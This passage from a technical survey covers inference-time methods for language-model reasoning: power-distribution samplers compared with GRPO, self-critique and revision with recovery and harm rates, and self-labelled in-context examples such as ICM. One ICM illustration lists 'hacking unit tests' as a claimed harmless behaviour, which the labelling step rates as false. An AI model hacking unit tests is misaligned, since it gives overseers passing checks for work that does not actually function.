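| Estimated correction | 75.8 | 40.9 | 70.8 | 34.9 |
| Power-SMC | 74.2 | 34.9 | 71.6 | 31.3 |
| Entropy-guided rewriting | 75.8 | 42.4 | 71.0 | 35.4 |
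| APPS with rollouts | 78.2 | 42.9 | 73.6 | 37.9 |
| GRPO (changes the weights) | 78.5 | 39.9 | 74.0 | 35.4 |

Karan and Du claim that their sampler nearly matches reinforcement learning and sometimes beats it. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it gains 25 points over sampling at temperature 1, but lowering the temperature alone gains 19 of those points. Over low-temperature sampling, the sampler gains 5.8 points and GRPO gains 9.5. With Qwen2.5-7B, the gains are 7.8 and 11.2. The original sampler therefore achieved about two thirds of GRPO's gain over low-temperature sampling, and APPS later came within half a point of GRPO.

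The cases in which Karan and Du beat GRPO by a wide margin are less informative. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct scored 73.2% with power sampling and 13.4% after GRPO. But the GRPO training used only mathematics problems and lowered the model's HumanEval score from 21.3%. Sampling at a low temperature was enough to raise that score to 58.5%. The variety of the answers from power sampling is stronger evidence for the method. When Karan and Du drew several answers per problem on MATH500, power sampling produced at least one correct answer more often than GRPO did.

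Comparisons among the 2026 samplers also need caution. For each benchmark, Guo and colleagues report the best of four entropy thresholds, which makes their method look better. Over eight runs, it beat Metropolis-Hastings by a statistically significant margin on MATH500 but showed no clear difference on HumanEval or GPQA. Much of the evidence also comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an unusually easy model to improve. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sharpen Without Search* that its scores rise even after training on rewards unrelated to correctness. The largest model in these tests, Qwen2.5-32B, still improved on MATH500, from 68.2% at low temperature to 74.8% with the sampler of Ji, Tutunov and colleagues.

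### Whether the samplers reach their target

All of this work aims to sample from the power distribution, but Metropolis-Hastings and the competing methods are guaranteed to do so only with unlimited computation. In October 2026, Talwar and colleagues argued that with practical amounts of computation, the samplers stay far from that distribution. In their view, the samplers mostly keep the most probable text and discard the rest, and the exponent α hardly matters.

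They give a separate reason for each type of sampler. In Metropolis-Hastings, the old and new texts often differ by tens of units in log-probability. A difference of 20 units is a factor of nearly 500 million, so the sampler favors the more probable text at almost any exponent. Talwar and colleagues ran 400 steps and found that, as α rose, the sampler increasingly behaved like a simple search that accepts only improvements, and then got stuck. This would explain why Karan and Du saw similar accuracy at every exponent from 2 upwards, which they had interpreted as robustness.

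Estimating the correction ζ from a few continuations has a similar problem, because the continuations differ so much in probability that the most probable one determines the average. The evidence is less clear here. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues found that the exponent α did affect their sampler, which worked better at 4 or 5 than at 8. But raising α in their method also lowers the temperature of the token probabilities that ζ corrects, so the change in temperature may explain the difference.

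For Power-SMC, the critique measures how many partial answers still count. If Wᵢ is the share of the total weight that partial answer i carries, the effective sample size is

ESS = 1 / Σ Wᵢ²

The effective sample size of 64 partial answers is 64 when all the weights are equal and 1 when one answer has all the weight. Talwar and colleagues found that it fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens. By the end, all the answers descended from six distinct beginnings. The finished answers had nearly the same log-probability at α = 1.5, 2 and 4, whereas true samples from the power distribution would have become more probable as α rose. *Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (2026) proposes a particle sampler meant to keep the answers more diverse.

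If the samplers are only selecting probable text, a simpler selection rule should work about as well. To test this, Talwar and colleagues generated 16 low-temperature answers in parallel, and every 64 tokens they kept the four most probable partial answers and duplicated them. They also tried ordinary best-of-N, and they trained a model directly towards the power distribution with Power-RLOO to test whether that distribution is a good target. Each cell gives accuracy on MATH500, then on GPQA.

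| Method | Qwen2.5-7B base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 / 28.6 | 73.1 / 35.9 | 38.9 / 29.1 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 / 31.4 | 75.4 / 35.1 | 41.7 / 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 / 31.9 | 76.9 / 35.8 | 46.6 / 28.0 |
| Best-of-N, average log-probability | 67.2 / 32.2 | 77.0 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.7 |
| Best-of-N, total log-probability | 62.6 / 32.2 | 75.9 / 36.5 | 43.8 / 28.6 |
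| Best-of-N with duplication | 70.0 / 29.7 | 76.9 / 32.6 | 45.6 / 26.5 |
| Power-RLOO (changes the weights) | Collapsed | 78.4 / 41.0 | 43.6 / 29.2 |

On MATH500, the rule with duplication achieved most of Power-SMC's gain over low-temperature sampling: 6.9 of 7.5 points with the base model, all 1.5 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 3.9 of 4.9 with Phi. Ordinary best-of-N achieved about half of the gain with the base model and with Phi. So discarding weak beginnings early seems to help, but weighting beginnings by the power distribution adds little.

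The results differ on GPQA, where the duplication rule scored below low temperature with all three models. Power-SMC gained less than a point with two models and lost accuracy with the third, so there was hardly any gain for a simpler method to match. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, and a score of about 33% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so most of the differences in the GPQA figures are too small to rank the methods.

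Zenn and Geiping reached a compatible result with other models and more benchmarks. They tested two power samplers alongside beam search, best-of-N and several ways of adjusting token probabilities. No method reliably beat low-temperature sampling across the benchmarks, even when they chose each method's best setting in hindsight. The power samplers found more probable answers, but these were not reliably more correct. Compared with ordinary voting, voting among answers from a power sampler mostly raised accuracy on MATH500 but lowered it on GPQA and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

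### When a model matches the target closely

Talwar and colleagues used Power-RLOO to separate the quality of the target from the quality of the samplers. The trained model gives an explicit probability to every answer, so they could track how close it came to the power distribution during training. Power-RLOO had the best scores on both benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including a gain of 5.9 points over low temperature on GPQA. With Phi, it trailed Power-SMC by 3 points on MATH500 and made almost no difference on GPQA. These mixed results suggest that approximating the power distribution more closely does not always improve reasoning.

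With the Qwen2.5-7B base model, training collapsed into very short, useless answers. This follows from the definition of the target. If a model gives one abrupt answer with a probability of 0.1% and spreads the other 99.9% evenly over a million full solutions, the abrupt answer is about a thousand times as probable as any single solution. At α = 4, its weight is about 1,000⁴, or a trillion, times that of each solution, so the million solutions together have only about a millionth of the probability.

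The test-time samplers avoid this collapse because they don't reach the target. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, Karan and Du's sampled answers averaged 679 tokens, longer than the unmodified model's 600. Instruction-tuned models may be safer because they have already learned how long an answer should be.

Other experiments from the same month had more success in training towards the power distribution. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had a model generate 16 candidates per question and used a frozen copy of the original model to weight them, without using any correct answers. Training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 70.1% to 78.5% with a single answer sampled at temperature 0.25. A DeepSeek model already trained with reinforcement learning gained 4.4 points, which is harder to attribute to temperature because lowering the temperature did not improve that model. Training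 also raised Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy at temperature 1 from 65.5% to 78.3%, but lowering the untrained model's temperature produced about the same gain. The standard error of these differences is about 2.9 points.

The method behind these gains departs from the exact power distribution at the point where Power-RLOO failed, so the gains don't show that the exact distribution works. When a candidate finishes early, the program keeps lowering its weight at the average rate of the unfinished candidates, which removes the reward for stopping. The trained models also sharpened less than the target required. In runs with a smaller model, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues aimed for an exponent of 4, but the strongest setting changed the token probabilities about as much as an exponent of 2 would. Talwar and colleagues also found a benefit from mild sharpening. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct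 towards an exponent of 1.5 and drew many answers per problem, the share of MATH500 problems with at least one right answer rose, while higher exponents reduced it.

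## Asking the model to criticise and revise its answer

With critique and revision, the model looks for faults in its own answer and writes a new version. Voting and best-of-N return one of the answers the model has sampled, but a revision may be better than any of them. It may also be worse, because the model can change a right answer to a wrong one.

### The Self-Refine loop

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its standard form. A single fixed model does every step, with different prompts for answering, giving feedback and revising:

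1. The model writes a first answer, y₀, to the query x.
2. It reads x and its latest answer, yₜ, and writes feedback. The prompt asks for feedback that points to particular phrases and proposes a concrete change.
3. If the feedback contains a stop signal, or the loop has reached its limit of four rounds, the program returns yₜ.
4. Otherwise the model writes yₜ₊₁ with the query and all earlier answers and feedback in its context, and the loop returns to step 2.

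In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. Its feedback was that this was slow and could be replaced with the formula n(n + 1)/2, which the revised program used. No person judges the answers. According to Madaan and colleagues, the method's only supervision is the worked examples in the prompts, which include examples of useful feedback.

The table gives their results for GPT-4, in per cent. People, or GPT-4 standing in for them, judged the preferences.

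| Task | Measure | One pass | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a dialogue | Preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing a text's sentiment | Preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | Preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code readable | Well-named variables | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Using up to 30 given concepts in a text | Concepts covered | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Speeding up code | Programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
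| Solving maths word problems | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The content of the feedback mattered. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 when it revised without any. Mathematics did not show the gains seen on other tasks because the model rarely noticed its errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems. When an outside source told the model its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five points.

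### Revision without an answer key

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* tested how well a model revises its answers on reasoning tasks when it isn't told which ones are wrong. GSM8K is a set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, and CommonSenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Benchmark | First answer | One revision | Two revisions |
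|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

The GPT-4 and Llama figures come from 200 questions per benchmark, so drops of two or three points could be chance, but GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA is too large to be chance. The wrong options in that benchmark tend to be loosely relevant to the question, and asking the model to find problems seems to push it towards one of them. Other feedback prompts lowered accuracy less in some cases, but none raised it.

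When GPT-3.5 revised only the answers that the answer key marked wrong, its score on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. This is not strong evidence that the model can fix its mistakes, because random guessing would have done nearly as well. Each question has five options, so trying two of the other four at random would find the right answer half the time and raise the score to 87.9%.

The same paper found a flaw in one of the Self-Refine results. In the task of using up to 30 given concepts, the first prompt did not clearly tell the model to include them all, but the feedback prompt asked which were missing. In the original experiment, revision raised ChatGPT's coverage from 44.0% to 67.0%. With an explicit instruction in the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% without revision, and revising those answers lowered it to 75.1%.

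Taking a majority vote among independent answers can also be more accurate than revision for the same number of responses. When three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's solutions to GSM8K problems, they reached 83.2% accuracy with six responses and 83.0% with nine. Majority voting reached 85.3% with six independent responses and 88.2% with nine.

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) combines revision with voting. The method samples eight solutions, puts each through four rounds of rewriting, criticism and correction, and then takes a vote. On MATH500, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% with this method, compared with 29.4% for a vote among eight unrevised solutions. The stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 81.6% with the method and 79.0% with the plain vote. But the full method calls the model 104 times per question and the plain vote only eight,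 so a vote among about a hundred samples would be a fairer comparison. Without the critiques, the two models still scored 55.6% and 80.4%, so most of the gain came from rewriting the solutions repeatedly.

### Repairs and spoiled answers

A single accuracy figure hides two opposite effects of revision. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. Repairs can only come from the answers that were wrong at first, and damage only from those that were right, so

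accuracy change = (1 − initial accuracy) × recovery rate − initial accuracy × harm rate

Setting the change to zero gives the initial accuracy at which revision stops helping:

break-even accuracy = recovery rate / (recovery rate + harm rate)

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted how often revision spoiled correct answers and repaired wrong ones for a range of open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B first answered 230 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems correctly. Revision spoiled 44 of these answers, a harm rate of 19.1%, and repaired 381 of the 1,089 wrong ones, a recovery rate of 35.0%. Accuracy rose by (381 − 44) / 1,319, or 25.5 points, from 17.4% to 43.0%. At the same two rates, revision would lower the accuracy of any model that started above about 65%. A model that started at 80% would lose 8.3 points.

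The table shows the same calculation for other counts from the same paper. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a passage, and Corr2Cause consists of questions about whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. All figures are percentages except the change, which is in percentage points.

| Model and benchmark | Initial accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even accuracy | Change |
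|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 35.0 | 19.1 | 65 | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5 | 48.1 | 4.2 | 92 | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 40.1 | 3.3 | 92 | +11.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8 | 20.7 | 1.4 | 94 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3 | 35.0 | 5.4 | 87 | −1.1 |

Llama-3.1-70B corrected wrong answers on BoolQ at the same rate as Llama-3.1-8B did on GSM8K, and it changed right answers to wrong ones at less than a third of the smaller model's rate. Its accuracy still fell because few of its initial answers were wrong.

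The break-even figure also predicts what happens if the model keeps revising. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the probability of a right answer after t rounds, on the assumption that the two rates stay the same from round to round. Writing r for the recovery rate, h for the harm rate and A* for r / (r + h),

Aₜ = A* − (1 − r − h)ᵗ × (A* − A₀)

With the Llama-3.1-8B rates, accuracy would rise from 17.4% to 43.0%, 54.7% and 60.1% over three rounds, then level off just below 65%. Repeated revision therefore moves accuracy towards the break-even accuracy but not past it. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses the same two rates and cites independent experiments by Liu and Meng, who built a similar model of repeated revision and tested it on proprietary systems.

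In practice the rates probably don't stay fixed, because the remaining errors are likely to be the harder ones. The same problem arises when comparing models. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% for a stronger DeepSeek model, which more often set the problem up wrongly. GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors after three rounds, while the DeepSeek model stalled at about 20% after the first. The 65% threshold therefore reflects one model's rates on one benchmark and can't be used to decide when other models should revise.

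### Results from 29 models

Zhang's full comparison covers 29 models and 82 combinations of model and benchmark. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause, while Devstral-2-123B's fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ.

The wording of the request also affected the results. Zhang gave 11 models the same initial BoolQ answers and five different instructions, ranging from strongly favouring the original answer to strongly favouring a new one. Each instruction lowered accuracy on average. A neutral request to double-check the answer lowered it the least. The instructions that pushed for a change increased the number of correct answers made wrong by more than the number of wrong answers corrected.

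If some revisions help and others hurt, a program could try to revise only the answers that need it. Zhang trained small classifiers, called gates, to make this decision from features of the first answer, such as its token probabilities, length and format.

| Model and benchmark | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
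| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

The gate turned a loss into a gain in the first case, made almost no difference in the second and blocked a large improvement in the third. Zhang also used a selection procedure to choose among the three policies for each combination. The chosen policy still did worse than never revising in 10 of the 82 cases. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records do not show for every case that the gate's training and test questions were separate. Gates also need gold labels, since a classifier must be trained on examples of helpful and harmful revisions.

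The large gain for Llama-3.1-8B also needs some caution, because its initial score of 17.4% on GSM8K is very low. Even the much larger Qwen2.5-72B scored only 40.9% in this comparison, while several models that write out long reasoning scored above 85%. Many of the prompts asked for a short final answer, so the initial scores may have understated the models' ability, leaving more for revision to fix.

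### Answers that the scoring program cannot read

Some apparent repairs involve no change in reasoning. For example, a model may work through a problem correctly but reach its length limit before stating the final number, so the scoring program marks the attempt wrong. If the model states the number when asked to revise, the revision counts as a repair.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated changes in whether an answer was readable from changes between two readable answers. Their main tests covered 29 combinations of model and task, using Qwen3.5 models of up to 9 billion parameters and Gemma-4-12B. In the 12 combinations where unreadable answers were common, changes in readability affected accuracy more than changes in the answers themselves. Revision appeared to do harm with one set of prompts, where the revised answers were often cut off, but appeared to help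 with improved prompts, where most of the unreadable answers were first attempts.

To test the explanation, the team took the models' existing reasoning and forced them to state an answer in a fixed format. This closed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent effect of revision and its effect on answers that were readable both before and after revision. Some of the remaining gap could be real improvement. Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters rarely changed a readable answer, while those with 0.8 and 2 billion changed them more often, frequently for the worse.

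Chen and colleagues also ran five smaller tests on two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Revision appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 27.5 points, but in all five tests the net gain was zero among answers that were readable both before and after revision. Zhang's scoring also counts unreadable answers as wrong. Zhang's detailed checks found few unreadable answers, but those checks cover two other models, so an unknown number of the 381 Llama-3.1-8B repairs may be cases where the first answer was unreadable.

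### Tasks where the model can check its answer

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, chose tasks where revision seemed more likely to work. One was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which the model must make every part of a logical formula true. Take

(x₁ or not x₂) and (x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₃)

If the model proposes that all three variables are true, checking each bracket shows that only the last one fails. Changing x₃ to false fixes it without breaking the others. Checking a proposed solution takes only one pass through the brackets, even for a long formula, where a solution can be very hard to find.

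The experiment compared five models on three sets of questions: 234 SAT problems; BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks; and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge. Each cell gives accuracy before and after revision.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, short answer | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
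| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2.5 Pro on HLE) | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

Averaged over the models, revision removed about two thirds of the errors on SAT and rarely made a right answer wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 74% of its wrong SAT answers and made none of its right ones wrong. On HLE, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and made 77% of its right ones wrong. Accuracy still rose by 2.5 points, but only because 89% of the first answers were wrong. A model that ignored its first answer and tried again would produce a similar pattern, so the HLE gain is weak evidence that the model was finding its errors.

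The SAT gains may be partly due to differences between the prompts. The first prompt asked for an assignment that satisfied the formula, while the revision prompt told the model to check the clauses one by one. Stav and colleagues made sure the revision prompt added no information about the problem, but it added a useful procedure. They did not test whether the same instruction in the first prompt would have helped as much, or compare revision with voting.

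The BBEH results give some support to the idea that the gain from revision depends mainly on checking. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated 23 BBEH tasks for how easily an answer can be checked and how much reasoning the task needs. The average gain from revision had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of checking and 0.54 with the amount of reasoning. Movie recommendation, which scored low on both, lost 4.3 points. Zebra puzzles, which are long logic puzzles, gained 16.2 points even though the two models rated them only moderately easy to check. The correlations are suggestive but imprecise, because there are only 23 tasks and the ratings came from language models.

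When no answer is clearly right, a model may revise for no good reason. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue meant to lead a teammate to certain words. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models' scores rose.

### Telling the model what is missing

Most of these tests use questions with one correct answer, but people often ask models for essays, explanations and legal analysis. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim et al., 2025) contains 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten yes/no criteria. GPT-4.1 graded the answers against the checklists, and an answer passed only if it met every criterion.

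The team tested 34 models on a first answer and up to four revisions. Without help, the models barely improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished with the highest pass rate, 31.3%, up from 29.5%. GPT-5 rose from 27.5% to 29.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 ended slightly below its starting score. These models repaired very few answers even though many failed at first, so high starting accuracy can't explain the lack of progress. The strict pass mark may hide some partial improvements, and results varied by field. In law, for example, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points.

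When the team told the models which criteria their answers had failed, the results changed completely. Claude Opus 4.1 went from 18.7% to 98.4%, and o3-mini from 19.5% to 98.2%. Two models also received the full checklist without being told which items they had missed. Their pass rates after five turns were:

| Model | No help | Full checklist | Told which items failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
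| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the models can refine their answers but struggle to identify what needs fixing. The middle column shows that this is partly because the models lacked a full account of what the graders wanted, which rereading an answer cannot always supply, and partly because they didn't know which criteria the answer had failed. Seeing the criteria produced most of the improvement, and knowing which ones the answer had failed added a further 19 to 22 points.

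The near-perfect scores also overstate how well models fix their own mistakes. For most problems, language models drafted the checklist from a reference answer, so an item can reveal part of the solution. When given only half of the checklist items, the models addressed those but made little progress on the rest.

### Finding the fault and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested separately whether models can find mistakes and whether they can correct them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for tasks such as sorting words and tracking objects as people swap them. Annotators without special expertise marked the first mistake in most of these solutions and agreed with each other almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of five models, located the first mistake, or correctly reported that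 there was none, only 52.9% of the time.

The team then told PaLM 2 where the first mistake was. The model regenerated that step until it produced something different, then continued from there. On the object-tracking task, this corrected 43.9% of the wrong answers and made 6.7% of the right ones wrong. Restarting from a random step corrected only 20.4% of the wrong answers and made the same share of right ones wrong. A second attempt therefore explains part of the improvement, but knowing where to restart more than doubled the share of wrong answers corrected. Even with the location, over half of the wrong answers stayed wrong.

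Small models can fail to explain their mistakes even when they are shown the correct answers. *More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) gave models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their own wrong solutions and the correct answers. The models wrote hints that did not reveal the answer, then tried the questions again with only the hints. Average accuracy rose by just 4.4 points, and some of that may be luck, because the models retried only the questions they had got wrong. The study found many of the hints vague or illogical.

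Newer and larger models still have trouble correcting some errors. *CCTU* (2026) tests whether models can use software tools while obeying constraints, and gives them detailed feedback when they break one. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.4% of its errors, and every other model, including GPT-5.2, corrected fewer than 60%. None of the experiments in this section used the strongest commercial models of late 2026, whose recovery and harm rates may differ.

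Fixing a known error can thus be difficult in itself, especially for small models and complicated tasks. But success depends more consistently on whether the model can find the error. Revision worked best on SAT, where the model could test each clause, and in *RefineBench* when the feedback named the missing items. It did little for mathematics in *Self-Refine*, where the model approved nearly everything it had written, and it made answers worse on CommonSenseQA, where the model replaced right answers with plausible wrong ones. Developers can also train a model to revise better or use a reward model to guide the revisions. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), almost all new systems base their critiques on an external signal, such as the result of running code, a retrieved document or a solver's output.

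## Putting unlabelled examples in the prompt

Voting and revision handle one question at a time, but people often have many similar inputs, such as two thousand product reviews to sort into positive and negative. A model can label some of these inputs and then use them, with its labels, as examples in the prompt when it answers the next query. Nobody checks the labels, and the model's weights don't change.

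Learning from examples in a prompt, called in-context learning, doesn't depend entirely on correct labels, because the examples also show the model what the task is, which answers are possible and how to write them. In *Self-ICL* (2023), an early method, the model writes both the example questions and their answers. Three such examples helped more than one, which helped more than none. Random labels worked less well than the model's own, but better than no examples.

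Some related methods do not change the model's weights but need a few human labels. *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations* (2025) starts from a small gold-labelled set, which guides the model as it annotates the rest. *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers* (2026) argues that labels generated by the model inherit its biases and errors, and instead puts unlabelled inputs in the prompt with a few labelled examples.

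### Labelling the whole pool together

A model that labels inputs one by one picks the most probable label y for each input x. Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025), in *Large (Vision) Language Models Are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*, proposed joint inference, which looks for the most probable set of labels for all n inputs together. It maximises

p(y₁, …, yₙ | x₁, …, xₙ) = p(y₁ | x₁) × p(y₂ | x₂, x₁, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, x₁, y₁, …, xₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁)

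Each factor is the probability of one label when the prompt contains the earlier inputs and their labels. A set of labels therefore scores well if each label is easy to predict from the others.

The best set can differ from the best individual labels. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, a model has to guess which sauce someone uses on burgers and which on French fries. It gives the combinations these probabilities:

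| | Burger: mayonnaise | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayonnaise | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Fries: ketchup | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Fries: other | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

Considered separately, mustard has a 35% chance for burgers and ketchup has a 35% chance for fries, while mayonnaise has a 30% chance for each. But mustard for burgers with ketchup for fries has a joint probability of 17.5%, and mayonnaise for both has 30%, so joint inference selects mayonnaise for both.

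If the table is accurate, choosing mayonnaise twice gets both answers right more often than choosing mustard and ketchup, but it gets fewer answers right on average (0.6 compared with 0.7). Joint inference applies one pattern to the whole pool, so it is right or wrong about many inputs at once. This helps if the model's main difficulty is working out what the task is, and if the pattern it chooses is the intended one.

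Checking every set of labels is impossible. With two possible labels, a pool of 2,000 inputs has about 10⁶⁰² of them. Gadetsky and colleagues approximate the objective by averaging it over short prompts with randomly drawn inputs, so that no single order of the examples decides the result. One version of their method then trains the model towards this objective. The version for fixed models, unsupervised in-context learning, needs only the model's text output, so it also works with models that users can reach only through a commercial interface:

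1. The model labels every input in the pool without any examples.
2. For each input, a program draws some of the others at random and puts them in the prompt with their latest labels. The model then gives the input a new label. On most tasks it does this five times with different examples, and a majority vote decides.
3. Once every input has a new label, step 2 starts again, for five rounds in all.
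4. The final pairs serve as examples for new queries.

On reasoning tasks, the examples include the model's worked solutions, which it rewrites each round. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Model and task | No examples | Own labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, average of 13 language tasks | 60.1 | 79.3 | 82.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, positive or negative film reviews (SST2) | 77.7 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
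| Llama-3.1-8B, subjective or objective sentences (SUBJ) | 42.9 | 74.2 | 89.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 42.5 | 52.8 | 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 52.2 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 37.3 | 36.4 | 38.7 |
| GPT-4o, sorting photographs into 100 classes | 76.1 | 79.0 | 79.5 |

Averaged over the 13 language tasks, the model's own labels raised scores by 19.2 points, compared with 22.5 for gold labels. The SUBJ result suggests that the examples helped by clarifying the task. The test set contains equal numbers of subjective and objective sentences, so a score of 42.9% is worse than guessing, and the model had probably misunderstood the task. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the base model with examples it had labelled itself also beat the instruction-tuned version without examples.

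The 39-point gain on GSM8K calls for more caution because Qwen2.5-Math-7B is unusually easy to improve, and the team removed badly formatted answers by hand before using the model's solutions as examples. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model learning to finish a solution in the expected form. The researchers also balanced the pools for the language tasks so that each true label was equally common, which a user with unlabelled inputs can't do.

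Self-labelled examples can help only a model that benefits from correctly labelled ones. Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model, classified 68.6% of the film reviews correctly without examples, 61.0% with correctly labelled examples and 54.3% with examples it had labelled itself.

### How ICM searches for labels

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) has nearly the same goal as joint inference but searches more elaborately. It scores each label given all the other labels, whereas the joint probability above uses only the earlier ones. For a labelled set D, Wen and colleagues define mutual predictability as

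P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled pairs in D), summed over all examples i

This score alone has a trivial solution. If every example in the prompt has the label "True", the model expects another "True", so giving everything the same label can score very well. ICM therefore subtracts a count of contradictions, I(D):

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

The weight α is usually 50. Simple rules define what counts as a contradiction: two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be correct, and two responses can't each be better than the other.

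Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The rules require exactly one true claim in each pair, so there are four ways to label the claims. Calling the second and fourth claims true gives a high score because both fit the model's concept of harmlessness. Calling the first and third true would be just as consistent. The model favours the second and fourth only because of what it learned about the word "harmless" in pretraining.

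The search builds up the labelled set as follows:

1. It gives random labels to eight examples and repairs any contradictions among them.
2. It picks another example, which may already have a label. It favours unlabelled examples that a rule connects to labelled ones.
3. The model gives this example the label it finds most probable with the other labelled examples in the prompt.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, the program tries every consistent combination for the two examples and keeps the one with the highest score.
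5. If the score U has risen, the change stands. If it has changed by a negative amount Δ, the change stands with probability exp(Δ / T).
6. The search returns to step 2 with a lower T.

T is a temperature that controls the search and is separate from the sampling temperature. It starts at 10 and falls during the search. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step, 6% at the hundredth and 2% at the thousandth. Accepting some bad changes early on, called simulated annealing, helps the search escape from a poor set of labels.

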